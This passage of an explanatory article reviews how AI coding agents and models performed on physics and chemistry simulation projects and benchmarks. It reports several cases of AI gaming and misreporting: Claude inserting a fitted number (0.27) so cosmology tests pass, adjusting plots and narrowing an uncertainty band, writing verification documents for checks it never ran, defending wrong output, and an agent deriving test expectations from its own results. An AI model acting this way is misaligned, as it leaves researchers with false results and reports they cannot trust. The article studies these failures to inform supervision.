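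The estimate shows that something is wrong but not what. To find the individual mistakes, somebody had to check the equations and code by hand against published rate laws.

### A speed four times too high

Chiang and He describe two kinds of silent failure. A false summit is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics. Silent drift is a wrong number or assumption that enters early and passes unnoticed from stage to stage. In the clearest case of drift, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 m/s in stage 3, when the correct value was 3.45 m/s.

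Simple arithmetic is enough to check the gas speed. The gas supply is 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute, measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. At the reactor's pressure the gas takes up 950 times as much space, and warming it to 300 K adds another 10%, so the flow is about 1,750 cubic centimetres per second. The tube has a cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres, so the gas moves at 3.45 m/s. The same calculation with the furnace temperature, 1,273 K, gives 14.6 m/s. GPT had probably used the temperature of the wrong part of the tube.

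The stage 3 criterion could not catch this because it only required the gas in the centre to move twice as fast as the gas at the inlet. If the inlet speed is four times too high, so is the speed in the centre, and the ratio is unchanged. Stages 4 and 5 had the same weakness, since a flow that is four times too fast everywhere can still speed up by the right factor and conserve mass. The error went unnoticed for 13 more prompts, until stage 6.

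GPT also left the copper foil out of a model. The early stages looked right because the foil doesn't affect their results. The omission showed up only when the simulated gas flow lacked the two peaks in speed that should form around the foil.

### What the written instructions changed

The published instructions saved most of their effort in the last stage. These are the numbers of prompts the researcher needed:

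| | GPT, without | GPT, with | Claude, without | Claude, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 to 5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

For stage 6, that is a reduction of 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude. The assistants also followed a rule more reliably when the prompt stated it as a command, such as "species transport must use ∇·(ρuY)", than when it appeared as background. Claude's first stage 6 model left out etching, although the summary of the literature described both roles of hydrogen. Chiang and He attributed this to the summary's wording, which did not make etching a requirement.

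The time savings were smaller, at least for Claude. All six stages took 23 to 25 hours without the instructions and 16 to 22 hours with them, including waits for usage limits to reset.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement another user could expect. The same person worked through every condition and must have learned about the reactor along the way, which would have helped the later runs. The instructions also named the equation that both assistants got wrong without them. Someone who already knows which equation is likely to go wrong can write that instruction, but a newcomer with a new problem would first have to find the relevant point in the literature, among many others that turn out not to matter.

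The worst episode happened despite the instructions, since all three models that Claude defended came from runs that included them. The paper states that the four instructions prevented every missing-physics and equation-form failure in the stages they covered, but its own list of failures includes two exceptions for Claude, the missing terms in stage 6 and a diffusion term in stage 5 that lacked the density. An instruction makes a correct equation more likely, but someone still has to check that the equation in the program is correct.

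### One operator and one reactor

The study has one operator, one reactor and 71 prompts. The operator also classified the failures, with no second reviewer, and GPT changed from version 5.4 to 5.5 partway through. The percentages therefore describe one person's experience, as does the paper's finding that GPT tends to carry wrong numbers forward while Claude tends to defend incomplete equations. Several newer versions of both assistants have since been released. The errors themselves are better established, because anyone can check that ∇·(uY) is wrong for a mass fraction in an expanding gas.

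Some evidence also suggests that the pattern is wider. Experts who reviewed models' work on the simulation benchmark *SimulCost* (2026) found cases where a model treated convergence as the only sign of success and ignored physical anomalies. The models they name are older than the two assistants here.

*LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (Castro, Schuchert and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. It simulates a device that uses electricity to turn CO₂ into carbon monoxide. But here specialists first wrote a detailed guide with every equation, constant, unit and sign convention, and several people then had Claude build the model from it. Three builds with Claude Opus 5 agreed with an equivalent model in COMSOL, an established commercial simulator, to within 0.7% of the peak current. Six more builds with no human input gave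 virtually the same result. With a good enough specification, the agents did not need a person to correct them along the way.

That specification took many rounds to develop. The same sign error appeared in five of six early builds, across four users, because the guide did not define which direction was positive. That error at least stopped the solver from converging, so people looked for it.

Castro and colleagues then planted one error in each of four copies of the guide and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8. The agent dealt with two errors on its own and a third after a hint. It never noticed the fourth, a missing correction for how slowly substances diffuse through porous material. That copy of the guide was wrong in the same way throughout, so no passage contradicted another. The solver converged, and the model conserved electric charge to about two parts in a hundred billion. One voltage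 was at the edge of its expected range, but the agent explained this away with a conductivity that the same error had inflated. Fitting the model to measurements then hid most of the error's effect. The finished model matched the experiment, but one of its constants was 41% too low. Castro and colleagues conclude that finding such an error requires an outside reference, such as an independent program or a measurement that the fit did not use.

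### Needing to know the answer first

To catch these errors, the electrical engineer needed the kind of knowledge that people turn to an assistant for because they lack it. A user has to suspect that reactions don't explain the missing methane before asking for a run without them. A user also has to know roughly how long graphene takes to grow before questioning a model in which it covers the foil in half a second. Users can ask the assistant whether the result makes sense, but in this study, asking produced better arguments for the wrong answer.

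The stage criteria partly solve this problem, because a newcomer can run a check that someone else wrote. Once told that methane cannot vanish without a reaction, for example, a newcomer can test for this in any model of this type. The researcher in the study had an advantage because the reactor and its operating conditions came from the group's own earlier experiments. A newcomer working alone would have to find the criteria in textbooks or papers, or ask the assistant for them. The assistant may well suggest good ones, but the user would then be relying on it for both the model and the test.

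Even the final models contained numbers that no criterion covered. GPT's first value for the strength of deposition was about 53 times too small to produce visible growth, and the corrected value gave a plausible amount. The assistants supplied the etching constants, without calibration against published data. Nobody had fitted any of these values to growth rates measured in this reactor. The final models passed their checks on the equations, so verification had gone reasonably well, but validation had hardly begun. Chiang and He therefore present the results as an illustration of consistent physics, not as predictions of how fast graphene will grow.

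## A cosmology program that passed its tests with an invented number

In April 2026, a coding agent put an invented number into a cosmology program and passed every test with it. Unlike the researcher who modelled the graphene reactor, the cosmologist supervising the agent was trained in the subject and had a trusted program to compare results with. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the project, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 2,100 lines over 12 working days and 57 sessions. The program, CLAX-PT, predicts how galaxies cluster. Nguyen used the output of CLASS-PT, an established program that does the same, as the reference solution. The tests came before the code, so the agent knew the correct output in advance.

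### Nine curves to match

A power spectrum is a curve that shows how strongly galaxies cluster at each scale. Sound waves in the early universe left small wiggles in this curve. Large-scale motions of matter have since blurred these wiggles, an effect called damping. According to Nguyen, an error of even 1% in such effects can bias what cosmologists infer about the universe from galaxy surveys.

The damping depends on direction because astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light. A galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift, so the galaxy appears nearer or farther than it is. Motion across the line of sight has no such effect, so the wiggles are more blurred along the line of sight than across it.

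CLAX-PT computes nine spectra. Three use the true positions of matter and galaxies. The other six describe the distorted map. For matter and galaxies separately, they give an average over all directions and two measures of how clustering varies with direction. In the finished program, the largest difference from CLASS-PT is 1.4%, and most are well below 1%.

CLASS-PT itself makes approximations. In *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026), another new program agreed more closely with CLASS-PT after the developers matched CLASS-PT's treatment of damping and corrected for three other subtleties. Agreement with CLASS-PT is strong evidence that a program is right, but a small difference doesn't necessarily mean the new program is wrong.

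### Fifteen problems

Nguyen documented 15 problems. By the paper's count, the agent solved 10 alone, Nguyen sped up 2, and 3 needed human judgment.

Most of the ten errors were made in copying a known method. In one, the agent stored a table of numbers by row, while the reference program, CLASS-PT, stored it by column. After a test showed a clear discrepancy, the agent compared its intermediate values with those from CLASS-PT until it found the step where they diverged, and corrected it. The agent had also mapped CLASS-PT's source code, about 14,000 lines of C, without being asked.

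Nguyen sped up the fix for one problem, a stray factor of h³. The Hubble constant is the expansion rate of the universe, and h is that constant divided by 100, or about 0.67. Its cube is about 0.3, so the affected results were less than a third of the correct size. The agent had compared the shapes of the curves, which a constant factor doesn't change, but Nguyen noticed that the size was wrong.

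The tally is approximate. The development log records each fix but not who proposed it, and the full session transcripts no longer exist, so the split rests on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's review of its session logs. An appendix allows for any total from 13 to 15 and sorts some of the problems differently from the main text. It lists ten problems that the agent handled alone, but one of them is the introduction of the invented number, which was a new error rather than a solution; excluding it leaves nine. By any of these counts, the agent still did most of the routine debugging by itself.

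### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

After 24 sessions, the three spectra for true positions matched the reference to within 1%. The other six were off by 8% to 86%.

The agent had found two ways to do the calculation in CLASS-PT. One uses the same damping in every direction, and the other lets it vary. CLASS-PT uses the second when it also corrects for a geometric distortion of the map. The tests did not require that correction, so the agent chose the first, simpler method.

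That choice determined the program's design. The program has to average the product of the clustering strength and the damping over directions. The damping can be taken out of this average only if it is the same in every direction. The rest then reduces to coefficients that the program stores in a table.

Suppose only two directions count, one along the line of sight and one across it. Clustering is three times as strong along the line of sight, and the exponent that sets the damping is three times as large. Where the exponent across the line of sight is 0.5, the correct average is

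(1 × e^−0.5 + 3 × e^−1.5) / 2 = 0.64

The simple design multiplies a single damping factor, e^−0.5 or 0.61, by a stored coefficient, which would have to be 1.05. At a smaller scale, where the exponents are 1 and 3, the correct average is 0.26 and the coefficient would have to be 0.70. No stored number can be both. (A factor of three is realistic. In Nguyen's formula, the exponent along the line of sight is (1 + f)² times the one across it, where f is the growth rate of cosmic structure, about 0.7 in the test case.)

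The agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions adjusting coefficients, adding terms and changing the integration method within this design. This lasted about four days, going by the dates in the log. Each change improved one curve and made another worse. The agent kept notes from session to session, so it did not try the same coefficient twice, but the notes did not lead it to question the design.

Nguyen first asked in general terms whether the design could represent the physics at all. The agent defended it and went back to the coefficients. Nguyen then explained that the damping in the distorted map depends on direction. Nguyen proposed a design that computes the full spectrum at a set of angles, each with its own damping, and then averages the results. The agent built it in one session. The errors fell to between 1% and 2%, and four of the six spectra passed immediately.

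The hint contained much of the solution, so the episode doesn't show how small a hint would have been enough. Nguyen acknowledges that nobody tried pointing the agent to the second method in CLASS-PT without explaining the physics. Six of the nine spectra failed their tests throughout, so the failure wasn't silent. The tests showed that something was wrong but not that the design was the cause, and the project lost time rather than ending with a wrong result. Nguyen now suggests calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have ended the search around session 30 instead of session 56.

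### The number 0.27

Two spectra were still off by 1% to 2% near the wiggles. The agent traced the difference to the simplest part of the calculation:

P = P_smooth + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_wiggles

Here k is the scale, with larger k meaning shorter distances, and Σ² is the strength of the damping. This part of the program used the same damping in every direction, as in the old design.

The agent left that unchanged and multiplied the correction term in the formula by a number, α, trying values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, the largest error in all nine spectra fell below 1%. Every test passed, and the agent saved the change.

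Nguyen had instructed the agent from the start not to use fudge factors, meaning numbers chosen only to make the results fit. The agent did not count α as one because it classified α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The theory does have legitimate free parameters, so this reading was not absurd. But each of those represents a particular physical effect, which 0.27 does not.

Nguyen asked the agent what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether it had copied the number from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it had no derivation and that α did not appear in CLASS-PT. Setting α to 0 raised errors above 1% in the spectra for true positions, which Nguyen took as a sign that the number was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Nguyen pointed out that this part of the calculation needed the direction-dependent damping too. A three-line correction moved the formula inside the existing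 loop over angles, and all nine spectra then passed without any fitted number.

The invented number had been in the program for 50 minutes before a question exposed it. The agent could answer that question but had not raised it on its own, and the test results gave a user no reason to ask it.

### Why one test universe is not enough

The tests that α passed covered nine spectra at hundreds of scales, but only for one universe at one moment in its history, with one set of values for quantities such as the amount of matter.

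A car's braking distance shows why this matters. The distance is v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration, say 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. Suppose a program omits road conditions and computes the distance as c × v², and the programmer adjusts c until the results match measurements on a dry road, which gives c = 0.0625.

| Speed | Dry road, correct | Dry road, program | Wet road, correct | Wet road, program |
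|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 6.25 m | 12.5 m | 6.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 25 m | 50 m | 25 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 56.25 m | 112.5 m | 56.25 m |

Testing a thousand more speeds on the dry road would not expose the mistake, because the same c is right for all of them, but a single test on the wet road would, because it needs c = 0.125. In the cosmology program, the scale corresponds to the speed and the universe to the road. The effect that α covered up varies between universes and over time. In the standard model of cosmology, the factor (1 + f)² is about 2.3 today, 2.9 about four billion years ago (Nguyen's test case), and 3.8 about ten billion years ago. There is no reason to expect a number fitted to one of these cases to suit the others.

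The second test has to differ enough from the first to expose the error. On a road where the brakes slow the car by 7.95 m/s² instead of 8, the faulty program is only 0.6% off and would pass a test that allows a 1% error. This could have happened in Nguyen's project, where the instructions called for tests with other parameters from the beginning, yet those tests did not reveal the problem with α. Nguyen reports no run with α = 0.27 for a universe with other parameters, so the claim that it would give wrong predictions there is deduced from theory. The claim is very likely correct, but the error offset by α was only 1% to 2%, so the results for a similar universe might have stayed within the limit.

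In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) tested which changes expose a program that does not do its calculation. For each of 32 problems, they wrote a program that rescaled and shifted stored solutions instead of solving the equation. All 32 programs passed on the original problems, and they still passed when the researchers made the source stronger, shifted the boundary value or used a finer grid. They failed all 64 tests that changed the problem's structure, such as its coefficients. A good second test therefore makes a change that adjusting a stored or fitted answer cannot reproduce.

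In the same study, a coding agent passed 1,162 of 1,450 runs, but in 125 of those passes it returned the known exact solution, which it could work out from the task's data, instead of calculating a numerical one. When the prompt explicitly forbade this, every pass came from a real calculation. Nguyen's rule against fudge factors was broader, and the agent interpreted it in a way that allowed one.

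Tests can also miss the conditions that code was written for. *Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) describes a program for gas flows in space that coding agents built over 60 sessions. One of its methods was meant to improve results for flows much slower than sound. The agent's version left out a pressure term, which cancelled the improvement, but it still passed the standard tests, which use shock waves rather than slow flows. Finding the error took a line-by-line comparison with the published method.

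### Other programs for the early universe

Nguyen's program builds on CLAX, an earlier program that an agent also wrote. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), an article Anthropic published in March, describes its development. CLAX is a Boltzmann solver, a program that follows light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe and predicts the patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote CLAX over a few days and tested it against an established solver, CLASS. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, knew the field only in outline and sometimes checked progress by phone while waiting in line for coffee.

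For a while, the agent tested the program at only one set of parameters. According to Mishra-Sharma, this greatly reduced the range of bugs the tests could catch, though the article gives no example of a bug they missed. The agent also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. It still brought the main results to within 1% of CLASS. The target was 0.1%, the usual level of agreement between CLASS and CAMB, the other standard solver. Expert groups had taken months or years to build such solvers, even ones with fewer features. Mishra-Sharma does not consider CLAX ready for production use because it does not match CLASS closely enough in some conditions.

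Both earlier projects had a reference program to test against. *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a program that had no complete reference. Claude Code wrote the program, which is about 12,000 lines long and computes small distortions in the spectrum of the microwave background. The tests missed five errors in the physics. The largest error made the radiation from electrons deflected by ions about a hundred billion times too weak. The program still passed 375 tests because the agent had taken the expected values for that process from the program's own output. The physicists found the error by comparing the results with published work. At first the agent defended the faulty output with a physical explanation, much as Claude did with the graphene reactor.

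Another of the five errors went unnoticed because of the choice of test cases. The program left out a slight cooling of matter as the universe expands, which distorts the spectrum even when nothing else adds energy. The tests all added energy, which produced distortions thousands of times larger, so the missing effect made no visible difference. A test with no added energy would have given zero instead of the small, nonzero correct answer. The physicists noticed the error only when they read the equation in a draft of their paper.

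### What one supervisor can establish

Nguyen intervened only when the agent was stuck, so the record has no cases where the agent was right and the physicist would have misdirected it. This may make human judgment look more reliable than it is. Nguyen also concludes that whether the program could be trusted depended mainly on the method of supervision rather than the model's ability. The project cannot show this because it did not compare different models or methods of supervision. A stronger model might have questioned the design sooner or never proposed 0.27.

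The accounts by Mishra-Sharma and by Baker and colleagues are not fully independent, since they share an author and Nguyen worked with Mishra-Sharma on CLAX. Other supervisors saw similar problems. Ho accepted the agents' work without correction in 20 of the 60 sessions. In 12 of the other 40, the main problem was in the physics or the numerical method.

*CAMB 2* (Lewis, 2026) describes the case most similar to the episode with 0.27. Lewis used AI agents to write almost all the new code in a major update of CAMB. The agents were good at finding a small change that made a failed test pass, but less reliable at finding the right change. Some of their changes met the accuracy targets through "a numerical coincidence rather than a physical mechanism", and Lewis had to reject them and tell the agents to look again.

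CAMB's accuracy check covers more than a hundred configurations, which vary the curvature of space, the masses of neutrinos and the behaviour of dark energy, among other things. For each one, it compares a normal run with a more precise run of the same program. Both runs could use the same wrong equation and still agree in every configuration, so Lewis also compares CAMB's results with those from CLASS.

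## A particle physics paper whose plots were adjusted to look right

Nguyen and Lewis could compare their results with an established program. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, gave Claude a calculation that nobody had yet done in full, so he had no finished answer to compare with. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Vibe Physics* that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a professional-looking draft within days, but its plots agreed partly because Claude had adjusted them. After two weeks and many corrections, Schwartz had a paper that he considers a valuable contribution to his field.

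### The task and the rules

When an electron collides with its antiparticle, other particles spray out. The C-parameter measures the shape of the spray on a scale from 0 (two opposite jets) to 1 (equal in all directions). If the whole spray lies in one plane, as it must with only three particles, C can be at most 3/4. Just above 3/4, the usual approximation gives a prediction that grows without limit, and the task was to correct this by adding up the largest terms of all the further approximations.

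Schwartz wanted to know whether text prompts alone could get a model to produce a publishable paper. He never edited a file or gave Claude a calculation of his own, though he did pass on results from GPT and Gemini. He chose a problem that was suitable for a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself. Asking for the whole paper in a single prompt had failed with every leading model.

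The three models drafted plans, and Schwartz had them merge these into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day, it had finished 65 tasks and written 20 pages. The project eventually went through more than 110 drafts.

### A formula from a different system

The worst error was at the start of the paper, in the factorization formula on which all the other results depended. This kind of formula splits a prediction into pieces that physicists can calculate separately, in this case one for the initial collision, one for each of three jets, and one for low-energy particles. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it.

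The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not spot the mistake right away. Confirming it then took him hours. Fixing it took one prompt, in which he told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new formula for them from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what followed.

The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), shows why jets need their own formula here. A common formula for jets measures their total mass, but C rises above 3/4 only if particles leave the plane of the three jets.

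The draft contained a similar mistake, a claim made without a derivation that a low-energy particle raises C in proportion to its energy. The increase also depends on the particle's direction, which this rule ignores. For example, if the three jets are equal and the particle carries 1% of the total energy, C rises from 0.75 to about 0.765 when the particle flies off at right angles to their plane, but cannot rise at all when it stays in the plane. Schwartz thought this part of the draft looked wrong and told Claude to start again from scratch. Claude then found the unsupported lines itself.

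### An uncertainty band that was too narrow

One plot showed the final prediction with an uncertainty band. Physicists estimate such a band by varying certain arbitrary choices in the calculation and seeing how far the result moves. Schwartz had asked for variations in the parts of the calculation that describe the collision, the jets and the low-energy particles. Claude left out the collision variations as too large and changed the curve to make it smoother.

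Readers use the band to judge whether a measurement contradicts the theory. Suppose the three variations contribute 5%, 3% and 2%. If they are independent, the total is √(5² + 3² + 2²), or 6.2%. Without the largest, the total is only 3.6%, so a measurement 5% away from the curve seems to contradict a theory it agrees with.

Schwartz says the plots were "too good", and that was when he realised he would have to check every step himself. The corrected plot looks much like the faked one, so comparing them by eye would not have shown which was right.

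### Adjusted parameters and empty checks

Claude had also been changing parameters until plots matched, as another Claude agent later did with the factor 0.27 in the cosmology program. Schwartz found this out by asking about individual terms. When he questioned one that contained ln 3, Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. The finished paper does contain a ln 3, which comes from the 120° angles between the jets, so a physicist has to derive such a term rather than dismiss it on sight.

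In another case, Claude replaced a formula from the paper with a simple product of two factors. The product gave the expected result when one factor was 1, but any product does that, so the agreement was no evidence that the code was right. Claude admitted to cheating only after hours of debugging.

Claude also reported checks that it had not done. Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas matched the known result in a simpler case, and it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper. At one stage Claude found no more errors when asked to look, although the central formula was still wrong.

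Asking again sometimes helped, because Claude tended to stop after the first error it found. Schwartz advises repeating the question until nothing new turns up. But he also noticed that if he pressed Claude on one point for long enough, it gave him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. Such a reply can be a starting point for a supervisor who already suspects the right answer, but it may also confirm a wrong suspicion.

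### Checks that work without the final answer

Physicists can test a calculation of this kind before anyone knows the result. Schwartz had to tell Claude which tests to use, and each one exposed mistakes in the equations or the code.

One of them compares the new formula with an older, simpler calculation. Resummed formulas often contain an exponential, and a simple example is

e^(−aL²) = 1 − aL² + a²L⁴/2 − …

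where L is a large logarithm and a measures the strength of the force. The older calculation gives the coefficient of L² independently, so if the two coefficients differ, at least one is wrong. For the C-parameter, the physicists Catani and Webber had already found that the coefficient is proportional to 2C_F + C_A. The quark jet and the antiquark jet each contribute C_F, which is 4/3, and the gluon jet contributes C_A, which is 3. The finished paper arrives at the same combination.

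Another check uses the arbitrary energy scale that separates the pieces of a factorization formula. The physical prediction can't depend on that scale, so each piece's dependence on it has to cancel when the pieces are combined. A piece taken from a different problem will usually prevent this cancellation.

Schwartz estimated that a student who did not know these checks might need two weeks for each. Claude did each in about five minutes once Schwartz told it which check to do.

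Schwartz also had Claude write out every calculation in detail and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Agreement among all three was a good sign but not proof, because in a few cases they all missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinite quantities, which left an extra log(4π), about 2.5, in the result. Schwartz found these cases by going through the calculations himself.

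### How far to trust the finished paper

Schwartz is proud of the paper. It contains a new factorization theorem, which is rare, and other physicists are using it. He estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. He says AI has sped up his own research tenfold, which fits the five-month figure. He also concludes that judging Claude's accuracy took domain expertise. Most of the serious errors came to light only because he knew what to question.

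Schwartz estimated the time savings himself and published them on the website of the company that makes Claude. The physicist Douglas Natelson, in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), calls him "not exactly unbiased". Schwartz had also picked a problem with established methods and a clear goal, where he was in the best position to notice mistakes.

Small errors survived even so. In the version dated January 7, 2026, one formula gives C as 3/2 times a sum over pairs of particles, with each pair counted once. For three equal particles at 120°, each pair contributes (1/3)² × sin² 120°, or 1/12, so the formula gives

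3/2 × 3 × 1/12 = 3/8

when the correct value is 3/4. The factor in front should be 3. A page later, the paper looks for the maximum of a fraction but differentiates only the numerator, and it reaches the correct maximum because the problem is symmetric. The calculation that follows uses a different, correct formula for C, so neither slip appears to affect the main results.

### A published idea from GPT-5

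Cross-checking the algebra is less useful if the idea behind it is wrong. In late 2025, *Physics Letters B* published *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* by the physicist Steve Hsu. Hsu wrote in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5. He had one model propose ideas and another check them, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. In the paper itself, Hsu credits AI mainly with checking results, formatting and exploring related work, and says that he checked everything.

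Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that the rule by which a system changes does not depend on the system's state. The paper proposes GPT-5's test for whether a nonlinear theory, in which the rule does depend on the state, conflicts with relativity. Oppenheim (2025) argues in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* that the test instead measures whether a theory is local, meaning that its energy is a sum of contributions from single points in space.

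| Theory | Result of GPT-5's test |
|---|---|
| Linear, local | passes |
| Linear, nonlocal | fails |
| Nonlinear, local | passes |
| Nonlinear, nonlocal | fails |

The result depends only on whether the theory is local. Yet the physicists Gisin and Polchinski showed 35 years ago that local nonlinear theories conflict with relativity too. When two particles are entangled, measuring one immediately affects the state of the other. In a nonlinear theory, the measurement would also change the rule that governs the distant particle, which could carry a signal faster than light.

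Hsu's paper had applied the test to a local nonlinear theory and reported that it passed. The correct answer for that case was already known, so the result could have served as a warning. Oppenheim also missed the problem at first. In the original version of the blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim accepted the mathematics and criticised the paper as unnecessary, then added the more serious objection after a closer look. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw when Oppenheim asked them to review the paper, and identified it only after explicit prompting.

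In a comment on the post, Hsu replied that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that the question deserves a closer look with the methods of quantum field theory. He added that one recent proposal fails the new test, and suggested that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. This is a reasonable defence of the topic but a weaker one of the test, because the proposal is nonlocal and would fail for that reason alone. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, Diósi (2026) also rejects the paper's central claim, but for a different reason than Oppenheim, arguing that the equation Hsu used remains consistent with relativity after the nonlinear change.

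### What later models changed

Claude Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and newer models calculate far better. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems that take leading physicists about a day each. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, each from a single prompt (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Its score was nearly 90% at first, and rose after it found subtle errors in several of the human solutions. Andreas Karch, a physicist who had written one of the wrong answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it comments on nearly all of them. In September 2026, a newer Claude completed a very large particle physics calculation that von Hippel had set as a challenge a month before (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*).

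Given these results, a current model would probably make fewer of the errors Schwartz found. But they don't show how often, over weeks of work, it would adjust a plot or report a check it hadn't done, because a benchmark problem has one definite answer and the model isn't defending a draft it has already written.

Schwartz now works differently. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a collection of programs that Claude operates and extends. Claude plans each calculation, but the programs compute every number, and "no result rests on the model's judgment". For the particle physics integrals, a separate numerical calculation can check a formula to hundreds of digits if necessary. Two curves on a plot can look identical and still differ by 1%, but an adjusted parameter has practically no chance of matching hundreds of digits.

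*哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (Sina, 2026) reports that Schwartz and 19 collaborators used this toolkit to complete 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. When Claude claimed a breakthrough in physics, Schwartz could tell at once whether it was real, and often it was nonsense. In other fields he could not tell, so he asked specialists, who nearly always found the mathematics correct but the result uninteresting. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) likewise calls many of the early connections to other fields technically correct but unremarkable.

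Claude solved a 20-year-old equation for a theory in which chance alone determines which tree species spread. It found that the mix of species in a Panamanian forest changes 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. The ecologist James O'Dwyer praised the calculation but told Schwartz that most ecologists would be unimpressed, because they already knew that chance alone could not explain real forests. He suggested subtracting the effect of chance and studying what remained. The collaborators then built a model of tree life histories that closely matches the measurements.

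## Coding agents tested on scientific software and published physics papers

The graphene reactor, the cosmology program and the particle physics paper are single projects, and people are more likely to write up eventful projects. Tests on many tasks better show how typical the errors in those projects are. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) had coding agents repair or extend existing scientific software. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) had agents recompute the results of published physics papers. Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of research tasks released by Terminal-Bench, a project that tests agents on command-line work. *SimuScene* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write short physics simulations and judged the simulations from the videos they produced.

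| Test | Date | What the model gets | What counts as success | Best score at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Science | August 2026 | Scientific software with a fault or gap (119 tasks) | Every hidden test passes | 47.9%, Claude Opus 5 |
| AInsteinBench | December 2025 | Scientific software with a fault or missing part (244 tasks) | The tests for the task pass | 44.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
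| PRBench | March 2026 | A physics paper and a list of results to reproduce (30 tasks) | Points for method, code, numbers and completeness | 34%, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | August 2026 | A piece of real research work (70 tasks) | Automatic checks of the result pass | 30.0%, Claude Opus 5 |
| SimuScene | February 2026 | A description of a physical scene (334 tasks) | A vision model confirms every point on a list | 21.5%, DeepSeek-R1-0528 |

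These scores do not directly measure how often agents fail silently, because an agent can also fail by running out of time or handing in nothing usable. Measuring that would require knowing how the failed work looked before the final check.

### Repairs that passed every visible test

SWE-bench Science comes closest to measuring this. The agent gets the unrepaired version of a program, a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs, and some tests it can run as often as it likes. After the agent submits its repair, hidden tests check the repair on other data sizes, boundary conditions and orderings.

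One of the tasks uses a real bug from the history of bedtools, a program that compares lists of DNA segments. To calculate whether two lists overlap more than chance would predict, bedtools has to count the whole second list, but it stopped counting when the first list ended.

DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every visible test in all 119 tasks but passed all the hidden tests in only 50. The other 69 repairs, or 58%, were wrong or incomplete, and someone who had only the visible tests would have accepted them all. Most of these were partly right. On average, the model's repairs passed 73% of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better on the hidden tests, passing all of them in 57 tasks, and slightly worse on the visible ones.

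Xu and colleagues sorted 639 failures by eight agents into four groups. In 33%, the agent corrected one part of the program but left other parts inconsistent with it. In 28%, the repair was based on a wrong or incomplete scientific idea. In 24%, the repair worked for the visible case but did not extend the same principle to other cases, and in 15% it treated only the symptom. The programs average about 80,000 lines, and the largest group of failures has as much to do with knowing a big program as with knowing science.

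### Fifteen electrons that became sixteen

A repair from *AInsteinBench* shows how a scientific mistake can slip past ordinary tests. PySCF, a widely used quantum chemistry program, calculates how the electrons of a molecule fill its orbitals. Each orbital holds up to two electrons, one for each direction of spin. To help the calculation settle, users can switch on smearing, which allows partly filled orbitals. For each spin, an orbital with energy ε is then filled to the fraction

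f = 1 / (e^((ε − μ)/σ) + 1)

where σ sets the amount of smearing. The program adjusts μ until the fractions add up to the right number of electrons. In the method used here, both spins share the same orbitals, so the program fills them for one spin and doubles the result. For 15 electrons, the fractions must therefore add up to 7.5.

PySCF had a bug that turned 15 electrons into 16, and the agent's task was to fix it. Its repair set the target with this line:

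```
nocc = (nelectron + 1) // 2
```

The double slash divides and rounds down, so 15 electrons give 8, and doubling gives 16 again. The calculation runs and can converge, even though it has one electron too many. The correct line divides by 2 without rounding.

Smearing describes an average, so 7.5 is a valid number and should not be rounded. Rounding seems sensible to someone who doesn't know this, because electrons come only in whole numbers. Most of the molecules in PySCF's tests have an even number of electrons, so they would not reveal the mistake. With 16 electrons, for example, both lines give 8.

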